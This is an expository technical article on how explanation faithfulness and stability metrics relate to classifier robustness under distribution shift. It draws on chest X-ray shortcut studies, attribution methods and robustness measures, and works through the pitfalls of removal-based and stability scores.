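# Explanation Faithfulness, Explanation Stability and Classifier Robustness under Distribution Shift

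## Background: explanations, distribution shift and robustness

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or an online comment "toxic" or "not toxic". Most current classifiers are neural networks with at least millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters alone why an input got its label. Researchers therefore construct explanations, which are accounts of which inputs or internal parts led a classifier to its output. They also test how accurate classifiers remain on data unlike their training data. It is natural to hope that a classifier whose reasons people can see and check will stay more accurate on such data.

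Pneumonia detection is a well-documented case of classifiers performing worse at a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They then tested the networks on new patients from both institutions and from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network trained on data from both institutions reached 0.931 on new patients from those institutions and 0.815 in Indiana.

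Much of the network's performance on images from its training hospitals came from identifying the hospital. Pneumonia labels applied to 34.2% of the images at Mount Sinai but only 1.2% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of its evidence highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. In the average NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

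To see whether pneumonia networks exploit this, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate and varied only how unevenly the cases fell between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 at home and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 at home and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. (Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are rough, but the gap that opened up is much too large to put down to that.)

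The hospital's signature is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training data but not after a shift. New patients from the two training hospitals are *in-distribution* (ID) data because they come from the same source as the training data. The Indiana patients are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data. *Robustness under shift* is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy on OOD data.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same problem in COVID-19 detectors and used explanations to trace its cause. Their detectors lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from another source. Heat maps often highlighted the left-right markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and changed more than when they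 swapped random patches of the same size. They also noticed that some dubious cues, such as the patient's sex and position, could be detected in X-rays from both sites. A classifier can use those cues and still do well on an external test, so good OOD accuracy does not prove that it uses the lungs.

The problem still appears in X-ray models. In 2026, *RoentMod* tested existing models using a tool that adds signs of a chosen disease to a healthy X-ray, and found that adding one disease also raised the models' predictions of others. This is consistent with shortcut use, though the tool may sometimes add signs that two diseases share.

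### How explanations are made

The heat maps above are *feature attributions*, which score each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by its influence on the output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by technique. Some alter the input and measure how the output changes, some use gradients, and some fit a simple model to approximate the complicated one. The most direct version of the first technique covers part of an image with a grey square and records how much the prediction changes.

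The *input gradient* consists of the derivatives of the class score with respect to each feature, all computed in one backward pass through the network. It measures only the effect of a tiny change at the current input, so it can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example in which f(x) equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 entirely because of x, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there assigns x zero influence.

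Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (a black image, say) and adds up gradients along the straight line to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the full change in output. The scores always sum to this change, F(x) − F(x′).

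*SHAP* uses an idea from game theory and treats features as players in a team. It measures how much the model's output changes when a feature joins each possible subset of the others, then averages those changes. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice SHAP approximates the average. *LIME* switches one input's features on and off, records the model's predictions, and fits a small linear model to them. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

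These methods can disagree about the same decision even when both are implemented correctly. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley approach behind SHAP splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. According to Zhang and colleagues, such disagreements can arise because many attribution methods in effect approximate the classifier with something simpler near one input, but differ in what counts as "near" and in how they penalise errors.

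*Grad-CAM* uses the coarse maps from an image network's last convolutional layer, each of which responds to a learned pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values, which gives a blurry heat map. Zech and colleagues used an older, related method on a 7-by-7 grid.

For language classifiers, *attention* weights are another candidate explanation. Transformers, the dominant architecture for text, already compute these weights to set how much each word's representation draws on every other word's. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs testing, and they cite several studies that cast doubt on this claim for attention.

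Finally, an explanation can identify *internal components*: neurons, attention heads, layers, or circuits (subnetworks whose parts carry out a task together). The usual method is *ablation*, which means disabling a component and measuring how the output changes.

### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what the classifier used to reach its output. *Plausibility* is how well the explanation agrees with the reasons a person would give. *Explanation stability* is how little the explanation changes under some named change of input, data or training run. (Some papers call this "explanation robustness", which invites confusion with the robustness of the classifier.)

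A pneumonia classifier might detect which hospital took an X-ray and ignore the lungs. Since most regions of an X-ray carry traces of the hospital, the classifier might use the token in one image and the border in a nearly identical one. An explanation map that tracks this correctly is faithful, but it is unstable and no radiologist would find it plausible. A map that shades the same rib for every input is perfectly stable, but neither faithful nor plausible. If the map instead shades a random patch of lung each time, a radiologist might accept any one of the results, but they are unstable and unrelated to the classifier's decision.

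The main danger is an explanation that is stable and plausible but false, such as a smooth, steady map highlighting the lungs when the classifier uses the token. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. They also want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests, because people can only rate whether an explanation looks right.

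The jumping classifier also shows a conflict between definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers often assume a model reasons similarly on similar inputs with similar outputs. Under that assumption, an unstable explanation must be unfaithful. But if the classifier itself switches cues, the assumption fails and the unstable explanation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies, but researchers have not settled how to measure that degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and must rely on proxies, which give conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

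Faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the classifier, even if the classifier is a bad one. If a network uses the token, a faithful explanation will identify the token. A high faithfulness score is therefore not enough on its own to conclude that a classifier will still work well at a different hospital.

### Kinds of shift

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift broadly, as any difference between the joint distributions of inputs X and labels Y in training and testing.

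| Kind | What changes | In chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(X); the link from input to label, P(Y\|X), stays | A new scanner, older patients |
| Label shift | The label frequencies, P(Y); the look of each class, P(X\|Y), stays | A winter with more pneumonia |
| Changed feature-label relation | How some feature goes with the label | The token no longer goes with pneumonia |
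| Corruption | The pixels, by a fixed recipe | Noise, blur, heavy compression |
| Adversarial perturbation | The pixels, slightly, in a way chosen to fool the classifier | An altered image that looks the same to a doctor |

Shortcuts belong in the third row. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the label, only the core part has the same distribution in training and testing.

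Real transfers combine several kinds of distribution shift. Every Indiana image came from an outpatient, while most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on inpatients. The pneumonia rates differed by a factor of more than thirty, and Mount Sinai's labels counted even a mention of possible pneumonia as positive.

Corruptions and adversarial perturbations are popular in robustness tests because anyone can generate them from existing images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to these synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. *Adversarial robustness*, accuracy on inputs slightly altered to fool the classifier, is therefore a separate property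 from robustness under distribution shift.

### Measures of robustness

The plainest measure of a classifier f is its OOD accuracy, acc_OOD(f), the share of OOD test inputs it labels correctly. Next comes the gap:

gap(f) = acc_ID(f) − acc_OOD(f)

OOD accuracy and the gap between ID and OOD accuracy can rank classifiers in opposite orders. In an example from Taori and colleagues, classifier A scores 80% on ID data and 75% on OOD data, and classifier B scores 90% and 76%. B has higher OOD accuracy, but its gap is 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for A. Neither measure alone is enough to determine which classifier is more robust. A small gap doesn't necessarily indicate robustness, since a classifier that guesses at random on all data has a gap of zero.

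*Worst-group accuracy* looks inside the test set. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a label and a spurious attribute, such as "pneumonia, NIH token", and the measure is the accuracy on whichever group fares worst:

acc_worst(f) = min over groups g of acc_g(f)

High average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on some groups. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures in which the background (land or water) usually matches the type of bird. Ordinary training typically gives high average accuracy on such data, but Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%. Rebalancing the training data raised this to 80.8%, and rebalancing with the true group labels raised it to 85.8%.

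To separate robustness from general competence, Taori and colleagues introduced *effective robustness*:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here β(x) is the OOD accuracy that ordinary classifiers reach when their ID accuracy is x, estimated by fitting a line to the accuracies of many such classifiers. If ordinary classifiers with 80% ID accuracy reached 70% OOD, and those with 90% reached 79%, then A would score +5 points and B −3. An intervention can raise ρ while lowering both ID and OOD accuracy. On neighbouring video frames in one data set, adversarially robust classifiers had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted data than the same model without the intervention. Reports that an intervention succeeded should therefore give both the effective robustness and the change in OOD accuracy.

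The measure is harder to use for comparing classifiers trained on different data, because a test set that is ID for one may be OOD for another. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) makes this objection to baselines that use a single ID test set.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness depends on ID accuracy predicting OOD accuracy in some regular way, and for many shifts it does so very precisely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. They rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹ (the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The points then fell close to a straight line. For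 CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a later re-collection of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variance (R² = 0.997) across 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Picture two classes as round clouds of points in d dimensions, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. The shift multiplies the centres by m and the spread by s, and pushes the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

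Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) ≈ (m/s) × Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)

with an error that shrinks like 1/√d. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to whatever the classifier looks at, so the push does almost nothing and every classifier suffers alike. The result depends on the shift being independent of the classifier; if an adversary picks the direction, the line can vanish. A shift in a shortcut seems closer to the adversary's case, since it moves exactly the feature that training taught the classifier to use.

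The same study found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance for two classes) to 95% on slides from the new hospital. For CIFAR-10 images with plain Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44. Models pretrained on other data sometimes fell on a different line.

Later work found that the slope can also be negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed this on several real data sets and noted that choosing models by ID accuracy will then miss the models that perform best OOD. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy labels together with nuisance features can be enough to cause this. The 2024 preprint of that paper includes experiments on coloured digits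 whose colour weakly predicts the label. The correlation was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were. On satellite images, stopping training before the network had memorised the noise kept the correlation positive.

Accuracy on the line, the strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, is more reassuring on some benchmarks than on others. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, and show that the correlation disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed the correlation, which suggests that those benchmarks do not shift the harmful shortcuts.

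In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.86 between ID and OOD accuracy on the full set of chest X-rays from a new hospital system. They then searched for a subset where the correlation was negative, and found one with 77% of the images and a correlation of −0.60. A search like that is bound to find something, so the controls matter. The reversal held for models not used in the search, including models from other architecture families. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the hardest images showed almost no correlation. The size of such subsets varied a lot, and on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, only about 6% of the images qualified.

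To be useful predictors of robustness, explanation scores have to separate classifiers with the same ID accuracy, or equivalently predict effective robustness. If classifiers with more faithful explanations have higher OOD accuracy but also higher ID accuracy, the line already predicts the result, and the explanation scores may add nothing. An R² of 0.997 leaves almost no variation in OOD accuracy to explain, whereas Camelyon17 leaves plenty. Explanation scores may be most needed on shortcut-heavy data, because *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared existing methods for forecasting OOD performance and found that they fail on data sets with strong spurious correlations.

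### Three questions to keep apart

Testing whether faithful or stable explanations occur together with robustness across classifiers requires comparing many trained models at equal ID accuracy. Even a reliable association would not show that changing one property changes the other, since a third factor could drive both. Varied training data is an obvious candidate because it was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts in the tests by Taori and colleagues. To establish cause, researchers need experiments that make a classifier more robust and then examine its explanations, as well as experiments that train the explanations and then test the classifier's robustness.

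*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) shows that, under its definitions, faithfulness also depends on the data the classifier is applied to. Its example is an animal recogniser whose explanations leave out marsupials, which is reasonable in North America but a serious omission in Australia. Similarly, a faithfulness score from Mount Sinai may not hold in Indiana, so faithfulness has to be measured again there.

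## How faithfulness and stability are measured, and what distorts the scores

Researchers measure faithfulness by altering the features that an explanation ranks highest and recording how the classifier's output changes. They measure stability by altering the input, the training run or the data and recording how the explanation changes. A distribution shift can raise or lower both kinds of score even when the explanations are no better or worse, because the shift also affects the classifier's confidence and response to edited inputs.

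### Scores for faithfulness

Let s(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts for input x, and let R be the k features with the highest attributions. Two widely used scores, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed for text classifiers in 2020, are:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

If R contains the evidence the classifier used, the probability should stay high when only R is kept and fall when R is removed. A good explanation therefore has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Both scores range from −1 to 1. A negative comprehensiveness means that the probability rose when R was removed, which *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) treats as a sign that the attributions may be unfaithful. Both scores depend on k, so researchers often average them over several values of k.

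Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives the review "excellent, not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive. It gives 0.9 to "excellent" alone, 0.8 to "not bad", 0.6 to "excellent, bad" and 0.5 to "not" alone. An explanation that picks out "excellent" has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.1. One that picks out "not" has a sufficiency of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0.3. Since lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, "excellent" ranks first on sufficiency and "not" ranks first on comprehensiveness.

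Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third score, *infidelity*. Infidelity uses the size of every attribution as well as the ranking. It draws random changes I to the input, predicts the effect of each from the attributions φ, and averages the squared error:

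infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which comparisons should count, so anyone using a score has to justify it for their purpose. The choice of comparison matters when a classifier relies on shortcuts. If a pneumonia classifier uses the metal token but can fall back on traces of the hospital elsewhere in the image, removing the token barely changes the prediction, and an explanation that correctly highlights the token gets a low comprehensiveness score.

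Some scores cannot separate good explanations from bad ones. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a test of whether the attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the input and the baseline. Integrated gradients passes this test by construction for any classifier.

*Deletion* and *insertion* curves extend the same idea to the whole ranking. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, describe the steps for images. For deletion, start with the full image, remove patches from the most to the least important (they used steps of 5%), and record the confidence after each step. For insertion, start with an empty image and restore patches in the same order. The area under each curve gives the score:

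deletion area = ∫₀¹ s(x with the top fraction p removed) dp

A faithful ranking should make confidence fall quickly during deletion, for a small area, and rise quickly during insertion, for a large one.

*Remove-and-retrain* (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a training stage. Researchers compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets, remove the highest-ranked pixels (for example, the top 90%), and train a new network on the modified images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels were informative, and the explanation method gets a good score.

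### Scores for stability

The *local Lipschitz* estimate looks for the worst case near one input. If E(x) is the explanation of x, it is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

Finding the true maximum is difficult, so a search usually gives only a lower bound. The estimate also depends on the scale of the attributions. If a network's outputs all double, its gradients double and so does L(x), though the ranking of features doesn't change.

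Rank-based measures avoid this. *Spearman correlation* ranks the features in each explanation and correlates the ranks, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. *Top-k overlap* compares only the k highest-ranked features, A and B, of the two explanations:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two explanations each have 100 top pixels and share 50, their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. For text, the simplest version is the *flip rate*, the share of inputs whose top-ranked word changes.

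Explanations can also change when someone trains the model again. Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, measured this by training a model 1,000 times, computing the average size of each feature's SHAP value in each run, and clustering the results. If the clusters are well separated, EvoXplain reports how evenly the runs divide among them, using the entropy

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log k

where k is now the number of clusters and pⱼ is the share of runs in cluster j. H is 0 if all runs land in one cluster and 1 if they divide equally. On a data set of breast tumours, logistic regression (about the simplest classifier there is) produced two clusters, with 663 and 337 runs in one division of the data and an H of 0.92. Accuracy was about 96% in both. In another division, a representative model from one cluster gave a tumour a 72% chance of being malignant and its counterpart from the other gave the same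 tumour 4%.

Bensmail's thousand runs used a deterministic training procedure and differed only in regularisation strength (the penalty on large weights), which cycled through a fixed list of values. When that strength was held constant, all runs fell into one cluster. The result therefore shows that an arbitrary setting can change the explanation with almost no loss of accuracy, not that retraining alone does so. The average of all the explanations also fell in a sparse region between the clusters, which is a reason not to present an average over runs as typical.

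To compare explanations across two data distributions, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define *ERI-D*. It averages the explanations over each distribution, P and P′, and measures the distance d between the averages:

Δ_D = d(E_{x∼P}[E(x)], E_{x∼P′}[E(x)])

ERI-D = 1 / (1 + Δ_D)

A value of 1 means that the average explanation did not change. The score takes little compute and needs no labels, but it is easy to misread. Suppose half the inputs get attributions (1, 0) and the other half get (0, 1), and a shift swaps them. The average is (0.5, 0.5) both times, so ERI-D is 1 although every explanation has reversed. ERI-D can also fall when the model treats a feature exactly as before. Suppose a linear model has a weight of 2 on one feature, and the shift raises that feature's average from 1 to 1.5. With a baseline of zero, the average attribution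 rises from 2 to 3 and ERI-D falls to 0.5.

When Sengupta and colleagues tested stability over time, an explainer that gives the same explanation for every input scored a perfect 1.00, while a gradient-based one scored 0.21. But the gradient-based explainer did far better on their measure of usefulness, with an R² of 0.87 against 0 for the constant one. Their main experiments cover noise, redundant features, time and model updates, and leave ERI-D largely untested.

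### Removing features creates unfamiliar inputs

Removal-based faithfulness scores measure how much a network's confidence falls when the pixels an explanation marks as important are removed, for example by covering part of an X-ray with a black square. Such an image is unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may fall because the network has lost evidence it was using or because the square itself disrupts the prediction. The score therefore partly measures the network's robustness to the edit.

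Suppose that two pneumonia classifiers rely on the token equally, but only the first was trained on images with random gaps. Covering the token lowers the first classifier's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, because the evidence is gone. It lowers the second's from 0.9 to 0.3, because the black square also disrupts its prediction. Comprehensiveness is 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the less robust classifier seems to have the more faithful explanation. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes low comprehensiveness as a sign that the model is more robust to the loss of the features. Across a set of classifiers, this could produce a negative correlation between faithfulness scores and robustness that is unrelated to the quality of the explanations. Covering random patches of the same size is a useful control, since the second classifier would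 lose confidence there too.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) checked three removal-based tests on networks where they knew how much each pixel mattered. They set a network's weights by hand so that it counted the pixels of certain colours and reported the most common colour, which meant that every pixel in a coloured patch mattered equally. They then made a second version that behaved unpredictably when a pixel had a colour outside the designed set, as a trained network might. For each version, they ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the truth and compared that ranking with the rankings from the three tests.

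| Test | Rank correlation with the truth, network ignores unfamiliar colours | Rank correlation with the truth, network reacts to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (removes random sets of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion became useless, and even without the unfamiliar colours it had been a mediocre guide.

The replacement value matters in real networks as well. Poolpol and colleagues tested explanations of a breast MRI classifier. When they replaced patches with an extreme dark value, removing patches in random order gave a deletion area of 0.355, and the attribution methods scored about the same, from 0.346 to 0.358. They also tried *attention masking*, which leaves the selected patches out of the transformer's computation instead of replacing them. Random order then gave 0.512, while Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both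 gave 0.336. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, went from slightly worse than random with dark patches to clearly better with masking, at 0.417. The order of the top two methods also changed, but the differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty from 116 test scans.

### Retraining and realistic replacement

Retraining on the modified inputs makes them familiar to the network, but it also produces a different network, which can use information the original did not. If the token were removed, a retrained pneumonia classifier could learn to identify the hospital from the image border instead and recover its accuracy. ROAR would then give a poor score to an explanation that had correctly identified the token.

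*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies another source of leftover information. A pixel can raise the raw score for "kite" and still get a negative attribution if it raises the scores of rival classes more. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so those with large negative values remain, and the retrained network can use them to recognise the kite. With 90% of pixels removed, all three attribution methods tested did worse than random under ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues had found.

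Their alternative is to keep the top-ranked pixels, remove the others, and retrain only the final layer on a tenth of the training data, to save time and stay closer to the original network. They score each attribution method by the area between two accuracy curves, one from keeping the pixels with the highest attributions and one from removing those with the largest absolute attributions. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients scored 20.0 and the plain input gradient scored −1.4.

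Cai and colleagues count that result in favour of their test because it agrees with theory. This argument is somewhat circular, since the test is meant to find out whether the theoretically better method is better in practice. The final layer may also learn to recognise objects from the outline of the kept pixels, regardless of what is inside it.

In the same experiments, integrated gradients scored 21.5 on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 for Swin-T, a transformer. A smoothed version of the method scored about 30 for both. The low score reflects a poor match between the method and the network, so a researcher who used only integrated gradients could wrongly conclude that the transformer is harder to explain faithfully.

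The other remedy is to fill the gap with realistic content, often from a generative model. This keeps the edited image closer to the training data, but Cai and colleagues object that the experimenter loses precise control over what changes. A generator trained on NIH X-rays might put an NIH-style border back into the gap. Cai and colleagues also note that most attribution methods depend on a baseline, so testing them with a different replacement can introduce bias. On shifted data, the experimenter must also choose which dataset the patch should resemble, because a patch that is realistic for Mount Sinai may be unrealistic for Indiana. Attention masking avoids this choice, but it works only for transformers, and Poolpol and colleagues tested it on just one model, which had 57% accuracy on a three-class task.

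### Confidence changes the score

Comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the top features are removed, can never exceed the starting confidence, so an unsure classifier cannot get a high score however accurate its explanation. If removing the top feature halves the confidence of two classifiers, one starting at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, the first scores 0.45 and the second 0.25.

This matters under shift because classifiers are often less confident on unfamiliar data. If average confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.5 at a new hospital, comprehensiveness can fall by nearly half even if the classifier still relies on the same parts of the input. Comparisons across many trained classifiers have measured how closely confidence and deletion scores are related, but the arithmetic alone is reason enough to doubt raw scores.

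A natural correction is to divide by the starting confidence:

relative comprehensiveness = (s(x) − s(x with R removed)) / s(x)

Both classifiers in the example now score 0.5. However, the correction assumes that losing the same proportion of probability means equal reliance. The log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), is closer to how a network combines evidence, and on that scale the first classifier loses 2.4 units while the second loses 1.1.

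Dividing comprehensiveness by the starting confidence also fails to correct for changes in confidence that don't reflect a change in evidence. If removing the top feature lowers a two-class network's log-odds from 2 to 0, its confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.50 and comprehensiveness is 0.38. Doubling all the network's log-odds leaves every label and the evidence behind it unchanged, but confidence now falls from 0.98 to 0.50 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.48. The divided score still rises, from 0.43 to 0.49. It seems safer to compare inputs with similar starting confidence than to rely on any single formula.

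### Stability scores mix several kinds of change

If an edit to the input changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the explanation should change too. A stability score that includes such cases partly measures how steady the predictions are, so it would be linked to robustness by construction.

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) therefore kept only pairs of images with the same predicted class. They rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to about 70,000 images, and compared explanations by Spearman correlation, overlap of the top 100 values and a measure of visual similarity. In some conditions, predictions changed in about 99% of pairs. The exact rates are unclear because the published averages by type of edit imply that roughly 13% of all pairs were kept, while those by data set imply roughly 35%. The two researchers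 also used ImageNet networks on two other data sets without fine-tuning them, so the ImageNet results are the most informative.

On ImageNet, the top-100 overlap was 0.31 for Grad-CAM (about 48 of the 100 shared) and 0.06 for integrated gradients (about 11 shared). FASS rescales Spearman correlation to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for unrelated rankings. On that scale, Grad-CAM scored 0.97 (an ordinary correlation of 0.93) and integrated gradients scored 0.60 (0.21). Part of Grad-CAM's advantage probably comes from its coarse maps, which blur out small changes. In the rotation tests, FASS compares the two maps pixel by pixel without turning the second one back, so an explanation loses points even when it correctly follows the rotated object.

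A network can give two inputs the same label with different confidence. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter rule, under which two inputs count as similar only if they are close together and the network gives the predicted class nearly the same raw score for both. In one of their examples, faint noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. They used a separate generative network for each image to produce better neighbours. However, their experiments allowed such a large difference in raw score that the rule did little more than preserve the label.

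Filtering also creates a selection problem. A fragile classifier keeps its prediction only on easy images, so its stability score is computed on easier images than a robust classifier's. Comparing classifiers only on images where all of them keep their predictions would fix this.

Stable predictions do not guarantee stable explanations. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered reviews and news items with typos, deletions, reorderings and paraphrases, and measured how often the most important word changed. They identified that word by leaving out each word in turn. BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models with about 0.1 billion parameters, kept the same label at least 99% of the time, but their top word changed in 47% of cases. For four newer models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the top word changed in 8% to 15% of cases.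 Counting only the cases where the label stayed the same barely altered these figures.

The models also differ enormously in size, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so this can't be attributed to the newer architecture. High confidence may also contribute, because when a classifier is 99.9% sure, leaving out any one word may barely change its output, and tiny differences then decide which word ranks first. Some of the edits can also delete the top-ranked word, which forces a different word into first place.

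Even the ranking of classifiers by stability can depend on the attribution method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (July 2026), Elangovan and Ting compared three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They used two relatives of Grad-CAM to make heat maps for each network at an early stage of training and at a later stage, after fine-tuning. Their stability score was the overlap between the areas highlighted at the two stages (intersection divided by union). To keep accuracy out of the comparison, they used only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

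| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by LayerCAM and DenseNet201 by Grad-CAM++, while ResNet50V2 is last by both. Elangovan and Ting therefore overstate the change in ranking when they call it a complete reversal. All three networks had an AUC above 0.99, so the differences in stability can't be inferred from predictive performance. The comparison is also between stages of training, during which the networks changed, so a low overlap may accurately reflect a change in the evidence they used. Still, the change in first place shows that a correlation between stability and robustness found with one attribution method could disappear with another.

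### Tests with planted features

All these scores would be easier to judge if researchers knew what the classifier used. They can plant a feature in the data and check whether explanations find it, but a trained network may not use every planted feature. In one AttributionLab experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects at the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an explanation that highlighted both would have matched the design of the data but misrepresented the network. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of their main network by hand.

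When explanations were checked against the known truth, small changes in settings had large effects. Integrated gradients failed the test with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, an almost black grey (20 out of 255 in each channel). LIME passed or failed depending on how it divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but was often wrong about whether they counted for or against the answer. Grad-CAM found most of the pixels that counted for the answer, but with blurred edges. These results come from one small artificial network with 17 layers, and a method that passes there may still fail on a trained network.

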